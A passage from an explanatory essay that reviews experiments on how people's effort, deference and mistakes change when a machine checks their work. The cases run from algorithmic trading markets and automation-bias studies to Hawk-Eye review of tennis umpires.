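| Jena | a program might be present; a word cloud described how it traded | one share, 15 rounds, six traders | 12 markets with a possible program, 12 told there was none | mispricing about 28 percent smaller |
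| Angerer and colleagues | a program might be present; its strategy was secret | two related shares, 10 rounds, usually nine traders | 8 sessions with the announcement, 8 without | mispricing about 25 percent smaller, not significant |
| Jacob Leal and Hanaki | a spoofer or a market maker might be present | standard bubble market | two versions with an announcement, one without | first forecasts further off; prices possibly worse at first |
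| Grossklags and Schmidt | an arbitrage program was present | prediction market with five related shares | an announced program against the same program in secret | prices closer to fundamental value |
| Asparouhova and colleagues | other participants might be using robots | one share, 15 rounds, usually eight traders | 13 sessions with robots, 4 by hand | bubbles as large and as frequent |

The results seem to vary with what participants were told about the program. Prices improved in Jena, where participants had an idea of how the program would trade, and may have worsened at first when participants expected a spoofer. When participants knew nothing about the strategy, any improvement was too small to detect. Bao and colleagues also think the form of the description may matter, since a word cloud could affect people differently from a paragraph of text.

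But the experiments also differ in many other ways, including the number of shares, whether participants could borrow, and where the participants came from. Only Jacob Leal and Hanaki varied the description within one experiment. Bao and colleagues report little difference between the spoofing and market-making versions, which weakens the idea that people respond closely to the strategy they expect. However, neither version described a program that trades at fundamental value, so the experiment did not test the most important comparison.

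Asparouhova and colleagues also say that the earlier positive result concerned simple opportunities for riskless profit, whereas traders who bet against a bubble take a risk. That description of the earlier result doesn't fit the Jena market, which had one share with random dividends and was much like their own, so this difference can't explain why they found no improvement.

The difference between the comparison groups may matter more. The comparison group in Jena was told that no program was present, while the one in Newcastle was told nothing about programs. Some people in Newcastle may therefore have wondered whether a computer was trading, which would make the two Newcastle groups more alike and any effect harder to see.

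Participants may also have been responding to the experimenters rather than to the program. The Jena word cloud gave everyone an idea of how a rational trader behaves. People who then heard that a program might be present could have guessed that the researchers wanted to see whether they would trade like that too. Those who heard that there was none could have concluded that the cloud no longer mattered. This could make bubbles smaller in the first group even if hardly anyone believed a program was present.

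The Newcastle announcement gave fewer hints of this kind because it was one short paragraph in a long set of instructions, for a session of about two and a half hours. But that also made it easier to forget, so the weaker result does not show that suggestion caused the stronger one.

Sample size is the simplest explanation, and probably the most important one for the difference between Jena and Newcastle. The two estimates are close, but only one is statistically significant, partly because the researchers analysed the data differently. The Newcastle analysis used one figure per session, while the Jena model used every trade and probably made the estimate look more precise than it was. Small samples are a weaker explanation for the larger forecast errors that Jacob Leal and Hanaki found, because those point in the opposite direction.

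On balance, the evidence suggests that the word "algorithm" does not generally make traders more rational, though an announcement may still have an effect when people expect a rational program. For overseers, a notice that "software may review some decisions" would resemble the Newcastle announcement more than the Jena one, because it omits what the software looks for.

### A replication that could decide it

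A convincing replication would need many more markets. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

markets needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much results usually vary from market to market. With this many markets, a study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the 5 percent threshold. With eight markets per group, as in Newcastle, a study has that chance only if d is at least about 1.4, which is a very large effect. The Newcastle result corresponds to a d of roughly 0.6. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 44 markets per group (16 / 0.6²), or 528 people for a single comparison with six traders in each market. If the true effect were half as large, the comparison would take four times as many people.

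Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2025) registered a smaller study in *Revision to "algorithmic trader experiment"*. It would compare markets of eleven people with markets in which an algorithm replaces one of the eleven. They planned nine groups for each version, with 20 rounds per group, and calculated that this would be enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation in the results of individual rounds. The plan has no version in which participants expect an algorithm but none is present, so it cannot isolate the effect of expectation.

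An experiment that did isolate it would use the standard one-share market, without borrowing or selling shares one does not own, so that bubbles have a good chance of forming. No program would trade in the markets under comparison, though a few other markets would need one to keep the announcement honest. The participants would be split at random between these instructions:

- no program is present;
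- a program may be present, with no description;
- a program that trades only at fundamental value may be present;
- a spoofing program may be present;
- a human expert who trades only at fundamental value may be present.

Before the first round, the researchers would ask everyone how likely the announced trader was to be there and what prices they expected. The answers would show whether a weak result came from people who did not believe the announcement or from people who believed it and traded as before.

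If prices improved only when people expected a program that trades at fundamental value, the description of the program would explain the improvement. If announcing a human expert improved prices just as much, it would matter little that the trader was a machine. If none of the announcements affected prices in a sample this large, the sceptics would be right about this kind of market. Any improvement might still be due to suggestion by the experimenter, but the researchers could check for this by asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was about.

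## The case that people make less effort and defer

An overseer who works alongside a machine may well hope that it will undo her mistakes, whereas a trader who pays too much for a share cannot expect that of another trader. If the machine will probably catch what she misses, another careful look is worth less to her. She may look less carefully or adopt the machine's judgement. Telling her about the machine could then lower her effort, but the fear of being caught would raise it.

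### What a mistake costs the overseer

A small model, meant only as an illustration, can produce either result. Suppose an overseer makes a mistake with probability m(e), which falls as her effort e rises. A mistake that nobody corrects costs her L. A machine catches each mistake with probability q, and being corrected costs her s, in embarrassment, dispute or damage to her career. Her expected loss from mistakes is

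m(e) × [(1 − q)L + qs]

The expression in square brackets is what a mistake costs her on average. Without the machine, that cost is simply L. With the machine it is a weighted average of L and s, so it falls if s is below L and rises if s is above L. With L = 10 and q = 0.6:

| Cost of being corrected (s) | Average cost of a mistake | Effort compared with no machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 | lower |
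| 10 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 | the same |
| 20 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 | higher |

Suppose a second look at a file would cut her chance of a mistake from 10 percent to 5 percent, and she counts the effort as a loss of 0.4. Without the machine, she loses 10 from a mistake, so the second look saves her 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and she takes it. If the machine catches 60 percent of mistakes and corrects them quietly, at no loss to her, the second look saves only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and she skips it. If she loses 20 each time she is corrected, the second look saves 0.05 × (4 + 12) = 0.8, so she would take it even if it took almost twice the effort.

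A better machine strengthens whichever effect is present. If q rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the average loss from a mistake falls from 4 to 1 when correction is painless, but rises from 16 to 19 when s is 20. An employer who buys a more accurate checker might therefore get lazier or more anxious staff, depending on what happens to people the checker contradicts.

As in the threshold rule, L and s cover only what the overseer herself bears, so effort that makes sense for a radiologist can still be much too low for her patients. The model also assumes that the overseer knows q. If she thinks the machine catches 90 percent of mistakes when it actually catches 60 percent, she will make less effort than is best even for her.

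In most of the relevant experiments, the machine goes first and the person sees its output before deciding, so the person is overseeing the AI. The model still applies, with s = 0. If the person accepts whatever the machine has flagged, her inattention matters only where the machine missed something, so a lapse causes an average loss of (1 − q)L. But these experiments combine the effect of knowing about the machine with the effect of seeing its answers, so they are only indirect evidence of an announcement effect. In a direct test, researchers would tell some people that a machine will check their decisions afterwards, and show them none of its output.

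### When two checks are worse than one

A person who makes less effort when a machine also checks can still miss fewer faults with the machine than she did alone. Suppose she misses 10 percent of faults, the machine misses 20 percent, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 percent. If she relaxes and misses 30 percent, the pair misses 6 percent, which is three times as many but still fewer than the 10 percent she missed alone. The pair does worse than she did alone only if she misses more than half of the faults.

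The margin is much smaller if the same faults are hard for both. Suppose the person still misses 10 percent of all faults, but 40 percent of the faults that the machine misses. If the machine misses 20 percent, the pair misses 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 percent. If she relaxes and misses half of the machine's misses, the pair misses 10 percent, which is no better than she did alone before she relaxed.

How much human and AI errors overlap depends on the task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people and an AI judged whether statements were true. When people judged without help, the correlation between their assessments and the AI's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Treating the two as independent was therefore a fair approximation for this task, but it may be a poor one for others, such as spotting faint shadows on a scan.

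Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a team than alone. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of pairs of human inspectors, earlier experiments found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner could even lead people to work harder. The researchers expected the second inspector to loaf when the first was highly reliable, but they did not expect loafing from the first inspector, whose work the second could assess. If they are right, people may behave quite differently when a machine checks their work than when they check a machine's.

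### Circuit boards that a robot had inspected

This concern predates modern AI. Skitka and colleagues studied automation bias in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and economists still cite their 1999 paper. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes both omission and commission errors in aviation and similar monitoring work.

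People who make such errors may still appear to be doing their job. Most of the professional pilots in one study looked at the display showing the automation's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) cite that study in *Lean back or lean in?* to explain a similar result from a simulated factory inspection.

The 42 students in the final analysis searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Each image was blurry except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board they uncovered and how long they took. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected, with red marks on the defects. In fact, the researchers had placed the marks themselves. They marked every defect in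 the first three quarters of the session and left five unmarked in the last quarter.

People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered around 90 percent of each board, spent about the same time searching and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the robot group kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager who monitors time spent or pages opened would not notice the lapse in attention.

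The result is fragile because it rests on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.06 or 0.07. Participants also signed up for either a "human–robot collaboration" study or a "visual inspection" study, so different kinds of people may have chosen each. People who worked alone had spent three quarters of the session finding defects unaided, while the robot group had seen every defect already marked, so the robot group may have been less practised rather than less attentive.

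Even taken at face value, the loss was small compared with what the robot contributed. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If participants left those marks in place, they and the robot together missed 1.7 defects, or about 2 percent. They would have missed 0.8 if they had been as attentive as the people who worked alone. But the people who worked alone missed about 20 percent of all defects, far more than the less attentive people who had the robot's help.

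### Recruiters who knew how good their AI was

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a model in which a better AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and she can always get it right by studying the application, but the effort subtracts 0.2. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, copying it is worth 0.75 and studying is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so she studies. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, copying it is worth 0.85, so she copies it. She is better off, but her employer now gets the wrong decision in 15 percent of cases instead of none.

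To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates for interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so he knew the correct answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI versions that were right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time. Those with AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

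| Version | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 | 72.3 percent |
| About 75 percent accurate | 30.2 | 75.4 percent |
| About 85 percent accurate | 18.8 | 74.4 percent |
| More than 99 percent accurate | 18.8 | 84.8 percent |

Recruiters with the 85 percent version spent 38 percent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent version. But they were only 1.4 seconds faster than recruiters with no AI, which was not a significant difference. The gap between the two versions arose almost entirely because the weaker AI made people slower. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

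The recruiters with the weaker AI worked harder than those with none, which the effort model does not predict. With s at zero, any machine that catches some mistakes should reduce effort, and a weak machine should reduce it less. The recruiters may have spent the extra time deciding what to do when they disagreed with the AI, or the warning that it made "some mistakes" may have made them more careful. Either way, giving people a machine and telling them it is fallible can apparently make them more careful than giving them no machine.

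The evidence on accuracy is also weaker than the paper's title implies. The difference between the two imperfect versions, 75.4 against 74.4 percent, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The weaker AI's advantage is clearer on a ten-point scale that also accounts for recruiters' confidence in each decision, but is still borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls).

Later retellings overstate the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". But Dell'Acqua estimated that recruiters with the 85 percent version did slightly better than those with no AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

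Their mistakes are also hard to blame on excessive deference. They followed the AI's recommendation in about 74 percent of cases. They were right in about 74 percent of cases, but would have been right in about 85 percent if they had always followed the AI. Better overrides would also have helped, but many of their overrides must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Corrections that take extra work

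Bengio and colleagues support their account of automation bias with a randomised experiment on 2,784 people, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. For each of ten tables, they saw a figure "according to the AI" and marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote these figures themselves, without an AI, so that they could control where the errors were.

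Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, as people would if they were avoiding work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was slightly higher in the simple comparison, at 68 percent against 66, and no different in a model with more controls.

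The summary by Bengio and colleagues mentions only the errors that participants accepted. Under the threshold rule for yes-or-no decisions, the extra effort of typing made participants want stronger evidence before saying "incorrect". This would happen whether the suggestion came from an AI or a person. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show that the AI made anyone try less hard.

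Other results suggest that laziness isn't the whole explanation. Offering half the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10 percent made no meaningful difference. The incentive was weak, since an average participant could expect to gain only about 7.5 pence, but Beck and colleagues also suspect that many people were already doing their best. More effort doesn't help much when people lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. Participants caught 82 percent of errors that looked like typing slips, but only 31 percent of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules.

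Attitudes to AI mattered more than money. About 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, and those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about these people may explain the result. The difference does fit Dell'Acqua's model, which predicts that people who underrate a machine keep checking it and so catch errors that others miss. Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven.

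### Less effort without much deference

Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment does include a comparison without AI. About 2,000 Americans judged statements drawn from Wikipedia, earning 35 cents for each one they classified correctly and a chance of a further $20. For some statements, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of how likely the statement was to be true. For others, they saw no AI estimate. GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024.

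Seeing the AI's assessment reduced effort by roughly a tenth. Participants spent about 45 seconds on a statement instead of 48, and reported using outside sources for 63 percent of statements instead of 69 percent. The reduction was concentrated in cases where the AI's confidence was high. In an earlier stage with 1,501 other participants, people spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a 50 percent chance.

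This is the best evidence here that people make less effort when a machine helps them, but the lower effort did little harm. Accuracy rose from 68.9 percent without the assessment to 72.3 percent with it, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort made people's own information only slightly less precise. When time is limited, it is also sensible to spend less of it on statements that the AI has almost settled.

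Participants did not defer to the AI. Copying its assessment every time would have been right for 73.3 percent of statements, slightly more than participants got right when they could see those assessments. They lost the most accuracy when the AI was confident, because they overruled it too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. These participants looked things up less without deferring, although the sceptics' opponents often treat relaxing and deferring as one response.

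Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would do only negligibly better at this task than the AI alone. They did not test how people respond to that model. If people still make less effort when an AI is confident, they would presumably check less when using a model that is confident more often. Stubbornly overruling the AI would probably also reduce accuracy more than it did with earlier models.

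*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured deference more directly. Participants recorded a decision about a medical image, saw an AI's output and could then change their decision. Judged by the dataset's original labels, 184 changes corrected a mistake and 59 introduced one. Going by the figures, people changed their answer in only about one case in ten, though committing to an answer first may have made them reluctant to change it.

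The benefit looked smaller when an independent radiologist standard replaced the original labels. On the 27 images this standard treated as unambiguous, 61 changes helped and 40 did harm. This may be because the AI had reproduced errors in the original labels, so that people who copied those errors appeared to improve. Scoring people against the labels an AI learned from can therefore make deference look like accuracy.

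### Experts at their own work

Many of the people in these experiments had no particular stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that suited their work. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that did find automation bias among experts on realistic tasks. Several of the other studies that found it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Expertise may not be the whole explanation, because many of the studies that found the bias used prediction tasks, which are harder.

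Professionals also usually have to answer for their decisions, and Bengio and colleagues list greater accountability among the proposed remedies for automation bias. In the effort model, accountability for errors that slip through raises L, so overseers have more to lose by relaxing, even when the machine catches most mistakes.

Experts may instead give a machine too little weight. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the nearly perfect AI raised the share of correct decisions by about 17 percentage points among less experienced recruiters but only 11 among more experienced ones, who were less willing to follow it. In an earlier study, Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists also made too little use of an AI's information, and attributed this to too little confidence in the AI. Withholding the AI's assessment improved accuracy in some cases.

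## The case that people change which mistakes they make

An overseer can respond to a new checker by making fewer of the mistakes it exposes and more of the others, like the auditor in the threshold example. She can do this without becoming more careful or lazier overall.

The best evidence for this view comes from professional tennis, where Almog and colleagues compared umpires' calls with and without Hawk-Eye review. They have revised the study several times since February 2024, when it was titled *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*. They led the early draft with a fall in umpires' overall mistake rate, but in the current version, from November 2026, they lead with the shift from one kind of mistake to the other and treat overall accuracy as a secondary outcome.

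### What Hawk-Eye review changed for umpires

Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), an article from the business school where two of the researchers worked, traces the adoption of Hawk-Eye to a 2004 US Open match that Serena Williams lost after several controversial calls in the final set. The men's tour first used Hawk-Eye review in March 2006, at a tournament in Key Biscayne, Florida. Players could make two or three challenges per set.

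A match has up to ten officials, usually nine line umpires, who each watch particular lines, and a chair umpire, who runs the match. Before 2006, the chair umpire could already overrule a line umpire, and television viewers could see many mistakes. Hawk-Eye made corrections faster and more public.

AI review also gave umpires a reason to fear a wrong "out" call more than a wrong "in" call. Only an overturned "out" call makes the chair umpire choose between replaying the point and awarding it, and either choice can anger a player and part of the crowd.

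### Working out what the umpires called

Hawk-Eye's cameras recorded matches for a time before players could challenge calls. These recordings show how umpires performed when the system could not be used to overrule them. Almog and colleagues had data on 109 men's singles matches without review, from seven tournaments (six of them in 2005), and 589 with review, from 28 tournaments.

The main analysis of accuracy uses only the 16,812 of 474,097 recorded bounces that landed within 100 mm of a line. About 3,300 of those landed within 20 mm, less than a third of the width of a tennis ball.

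The cameras recorded where each ball landed but not the umpire's call, so the researchers inferred the call from what happened next. If a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, or the rally went on for at least three more strokes, the umpire must have called it in. If every ball in a point landed in and the last player to hit one still lost, someone must have called it out. If a first serve landed in but a second serve followed, someone must have wrongly called the first one out.

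For matches with review, they also had to find the calls that Hawk-Eye had changed. They used official records of players' challenges and linked 99.3 percent of the challenges to individual points. When they checked 43 of these matches on video, they found that 4.9 percent of the challenges were linked to the wrong point.

These rules can miss a wrong "in" call if the opponent plays on and wins the point a stroke or two later. With review, the same opponent might stop and challenge the call, and the mistake would enter the records. Better detection could therefore explain part of any increase in wrong "in" calls, but it would not explain a fall in wrong "out" calls.

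### More balls called in

Umpires called "in" on 42.8 percent of balls within 20 mm of the line when there was no review, and on 49.0 percent when there was. These figures are adjusted for ball speed, score and type of match.

With review, umpires called more balls in, so they made fewer mistakes on balls that were in and more on balls that were out. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, they wrongly called 25.0 percent in without review and 33.5 percent with it. Wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points on balls up to 20 mm inside the line and by 7.7 points on balls 20 to 40 mm inside.

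Taken separately, the increase just outside the line narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the fall just inside it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). The contrast between the two sides is clearer. The change just outside was 14.5 points greater than the average change in the two groups inside (p = 0.034).

The raw counts for all balls within 100 mm of a line show the same pattern in a milder form:

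| Mistakes | Without review | With review, before corrections | With review, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In" balls called out | 15.1 percent | 11.8 percent | 9.2 percent |
| "Out" balls called in | 12.4 percent | 13.2 percent | 8.8 percent |
| All balls called wrongly | 13.9 percent | 12.5 percent | 9.0 percent |

Before any corrections, the overall mistake rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with review. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the balls, points and matches, the gap shrank to 1.1 percentage points, about 8 percent of the original rate. The standard error was 0.8 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. The tennis data therefore give only weak support to the view that people become more careful when an AI can overrule them. They also give no sign that umpires relaxed, although nobody measured their effort directly.

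The last column shows the rate of wrong calls that stood, which is what players experienced. It fell by almost five points, and Hawk-Eye's corrections account for about 70 percent of that fall. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that "final decisions are way better" with the system. A change in the umpires' own mistakes can matter a good deal for the study of human behaviour even if it matters less to players than the corrections do.

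To see whether umpires had moved their threshold or were seeing better, Almog and colleagues plotted the chance of an "in" call against where the ball landed. The curve is low for balls well outside the line and high for balls well inside. Sharper perception would make it rise more steeply near the line, whereas a moved threshold would shift it sideways. They reported in an earlier draft that the middle of the curve was about equally steep with and without review, so the change for the closest balls looks like a moved threshold.

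### A slow change, clearest in early rounds

The share of close balls called in rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month once players could challenge. Within the review period, the same pattern of errors appeared before and after the middle of 2007, but it was stronger after.

Umpires knew from the first day that Hawk-Eye could overrule them, so an effect of the announcement alone should have appeared quickly. The gradual change suggests that many umpires adapted after seeing Hawk-Eye correct them or their colleagues. A study that lasted a few weeks might have found little change.

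The shift also appears larger in the early rounds of tournaments. From the quarter-finals onwards, the changes are not statistically significant at any distance from the line. Tournaments give their later matches to umpires who have performed well, so it may be that less skilled umpires protect themselves more. Almog and colleagues point to a similar pattern in a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, who found that less skilled radiologists tend to worry more about missing pneumonia, and so diagnose it more often in healthy patients.

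But only about 40 of the matches without review were quarter-finals or later, too few to reliably detect a modest change. The researchers did not formally test whether early and late rounds differed, and they had no data on individual umpires' skill.

### Serves and other shots

In earlier drafts, Almog and colleagues found that umpires made more mistakes on the closest serves once review began. For serves within 20 mm of the line, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from 31.9 percent, a 23 percent increase. For other shots that close to the line, the rate fell by 3.1 points, but the change was not statistically significant. For balls 20 to 100 mm from the line, the rate fell by roughly two points on both serves and other shots.

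Their explanation is that umpires can't concentrate much harder on a serve, because they know roughly when and where the ball will land and are already watching the line. During a rally the ball can land near any line at almost any moment, so umpires have more room to improve their concentration. Review gave them a reason to pay more attention and to call more balls in, but on serves only the second was easy.

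A shift in threshold alone can raise the total number of mistakes. Suppose an umpire judges 100 very close serves, half of them in and half out, and makes 15 mistakes of each kind. If that is the lowest total she can reach by moving her threshold, any shift will add at least as many mistakes as it prevents. Calling more balls in might cut her wrong "out" calls from 15 to 10 but raise her wrong "in" calls from 15 to 24, for a total of 34 mistakes instead of 30. If she could also watch more closely, as in a rally, she might avoid enough mistakes of both kinds to bring the total below 30.

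Serves differ from other shots in speed and in how much attention they already receive. They averaged about 150 kilometres an hour in the data, against 83 for other shots, so umpires may have been unable to judge them better even by trying harder. Unlike the main estimates in the current version of the paper, the estimates for serves and other shots did not allow for similarities between matches at the same tournament, so they are probably less certain than they appear.

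### What umpires did after a correction

Almog and colleagues tested whether umpires react to corrections by looking at whether their calls changed later in the same match. Umpires called fewer close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "in" call, and more of them in after it overturned an "out" call. The reaction to an overturned "out" call was larger, by 8.9 points for each additional correction (p = 0.032), which is consistent with umpires finding those corrections more unpleasant.

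Part of the swing may be a statistical artefact, because the analysis compares calls within the same match and a match has only about five balls within 20 mm of a line. Suppose the umpires call three of five such balls in, and Hawk-Eye overturns the first of those three. Only two of the other four balls were called in, so the rate appears to drop from 60 percent to 50 percent even if no umpire reacted. The same arithmetic produces an apparent rise after an overturned "out" call. The artefact should be about the same size in both directions, so it does not easily explain why one reaction was larger.

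Comparing overturned calls with calls that were challenged but upheld removes some of this problem, because the umpire is reviewed in both cases but shown to be wrong only in the first. After an overturned "out" call, later calls moved towards "in" by 11.5 points more than after an upheld one (p = 0.004). After an overturned "in" call, they moved towards "out" by 6.7 points more than after an upheld one (p = 0.078). Umpires therefore seem to have reacted to being corrected, not merely to being reviewed.

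The evidence that wrong "out" calls hurt more is weaker. The difference between 11.5 and 6.7 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.363). So could the larger reaction to overturned "out" calls when the researchers estimated separate effects for one, two, and three or more corrections.

The data also cover whole crews rather than individual umpires. With nine line umpires on court, the next close call often falls to someone other than the umpire Hawk-Eye just corrected. Umpires may learn from a colleague's embarrassment, or the chair umpire may become more willing to overrule line umpires' calls in one direction. Either would change the crew's calls, but only the first is similar to how an overseer who fears for her own reputation would behave.

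### Putting a price on being overruled

In earlier drafts, Almog and colleagues used a model of attention to estimate how much umpires disliked being overruled. They have dropped the model from the current version, but it illustrates the assumptions needed to estimate that dislike from a pattern of calls.

The umpire gets a utility of 1 from a correct call and 0 from a mistake that nobody corrects. If Hawk-Eye corrects the mistake, the umpire gets 1 + c, where the 1 reflects the right call standing in the end and c, normally negative, is the unpleasantness of being caught. With c = 0, the umpire cares only about the final result. At c = −1, a corrected mistake is as bad as an uncorrected one, which is the point in the effort model where s equals L and the machine leaves effort unchanged. If c is below −1, the umpire would rather the mistake went uncorrected.

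If Hawk-Eye corrects a share q of mistakes, the average loss from making one is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−c) = 1 − q(1 + c)

Umpires can reduce their mistakes by paying attention, but attention is costly. In the model, the cost is proportional to how much watching the ball reduces the umpire's uncertainty about where it landed. The constant of proportionality, κ (kappa), can differ between balls that land in and balls that land out. This allows for the possibility that one kind is harder to see correctly. For balls that land in, the best level of attention satisfies

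ln [P(in | called in) / P(in | called out)] = (loss from a wrong "out" call) / κ

The left-hand side grows as the umpire's calls become more informative. The calls should be more informative when mistakes have worse consequences, and less informative when attention takes more effort.

The first stage estimates κ from calls in matches without review, where the loss from a mistake is 1 by definition. The second stage estimates c from how the calls change under review. It assumes that review does not make the ball any harder or easier to see, so κ stays the same and any change in the calls must come from a change in the loss.

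The call counts in the current version are enough to follow the calculation for balls within 100 mm of a line. Without review, 89.2 percent of the balls called in and 17.2 percent of the balls called out had landed in. The ratio of these percentages is 5.18 and its natural logarithm is 1.644, so κ = 1 / 1.644 = 0.608. With review, the percentages were 88.3 and 13.4, the ratio was 6.60 and its logarithm was 1.887. The loss from a wrong "out" call must therefore have been 0.608 × 1.887 = 1.148. On average, umpires behaved as if the loss from these mistakes had risen by about 15 percent.

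Hawk-Eye corrected only 21.6 percent of wrong "out" calls, and the model attributes the whole increase to those corrected calls. Solving 1 − 0.216 × (1 + c) = 1.148 gives c = −1.68, so an overturned "out" call was 68 percent worse for the umpire than an uncorrected one. The same calculation for wrong "in" calls gives c = −0.95, so an overturned "in" call was about as bad for the umpire as an uncorrected one.

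The published estimates differed between drafts. In February 2024, the researchers concluded that umpires cared twice as much about wrong "out" calls under review. In a February 2025 draft, the estimated penalties were −1.374 for wrong "out" calls and −0.903 for wrong "in" calls. An uncorrected mistake carries a loss of 1, so an overturned "out" call was 37 percent worse than an uncorrected mistake.

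The size of the penalty is so unstable partly because the calculation divides a small change in behaviour by the share of mistakes that Hawk-Eye corrected (0.216), which multiplies any error by almost five. If the true loss were 1.10 instead of 1.148, c would be −1.46 instead of −1.68.

Almog and colleagues also used a more cautious method that assumes no particular formula for how much effort attention takes. It requires only that umpires could not have done better by swapping all their calls of one kind for the other, or by watching matches with review the way they watched matches without it, or vice versa. For balls within 20 mm, this method put the loss from an overturned "out" call between 1 and about 3, assuming that an overturned "in" call was as bad as an uncorrected one. The data therefore give some indication of which mistake umpires minded more, but very little of how much more.

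### Fear, learning or a safety net

In the model, every change in umpires' behaviour reflects how they felt about being overruled, but they could have called more balls in for other reasons.

One explanation is that umpires relied on Hawk-Eye to fix their mistakes. The system corrected 33.8 percent of wrong "in" calls but only 21.6 percent of wrong "out" calls, so an umpire who cared only about the final decision could call a doubtful ball in and leave the player to challenge it. This would be a kind of deference, and it would shift calls towards "in" much as a fear of awkward scenes would. But umpires called fewer balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "in" call, which counts against this explanation, because an umpire who was content to rely on the system's corrections would have no reason to change.

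The correction rates also suggest that a general dislike of being corrected does not explain the shift well. Hawk-Eye was more likely to expose wrong "in" calls, so umpires who minded both kinds of correction equally should have tried harder to avoid those. Instead, they shifted toward wrong "in" calls. Fear of correction can explain this only if umpires found an overturned "out" call considerably worse than an overturned "in" call.

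Learning is a more serious alternative explanation. Almog and colleagues cite research by Whitney and colleagues on the 2007 Wimbledon tournament, which found that umpires wrongly called balls out more often than they wrongly called balls in. People tend to see a moving object as slightly further along its path than it is, so a ball that lands on the line can appear to land beyond it. If umpires learned about this bias from Hawk-Eye's replays, they could have corrected for it without being afraid of anything.

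The overall counts fit this explanation fairly well. Without review, umpires made 217 wrong "out" calls and 147 wrong "in" calls on balls within 100 mm of a line. With review, they made 890 and 879, almost an even split. But correcting a bias should make people more accurate, and umpires became less accurate on the closest serves. That drop is easier to explain if they were protecting themselves, though the serve result is not strong enough to show which explanation is right.

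The researchers also considered whether officials had told umpires to call more balls in. A leading official involved in introducing Hawk-Eye told them that this had not happened.

An employer should care which explanation is right. If overseers learn from a checker that they have been making one kind of mistake too often, their new mix of mistakes is probably an improvement. If they are trying to avoid embarrassment, the new mix may benefit only them.

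### Seven tournaments without review

The comparison is between earlier and later tournaments, and umpires were not randomly assigned to work with or without review. Any other change between 2005 and 2008 that made umpires more willing to call balls in could have produced the same result. A general improvement or decline in umpiring could not, because mistakes rose just outside the line and fell just inside it. The official also said that the umpires' training and instructions, and the pool they came from, stayed the same.

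The comparison group had only seven tournaments, so a few unusual weeks could greatly affect the result. Almog and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tournaments held both with and without review, such as Miami and Cincinnati. The contrast between the two sides of the line fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.152). It stayed between 7.7 and 12.5 points when they left out each of these tournaments in turn, so no single tournament accounted for it.

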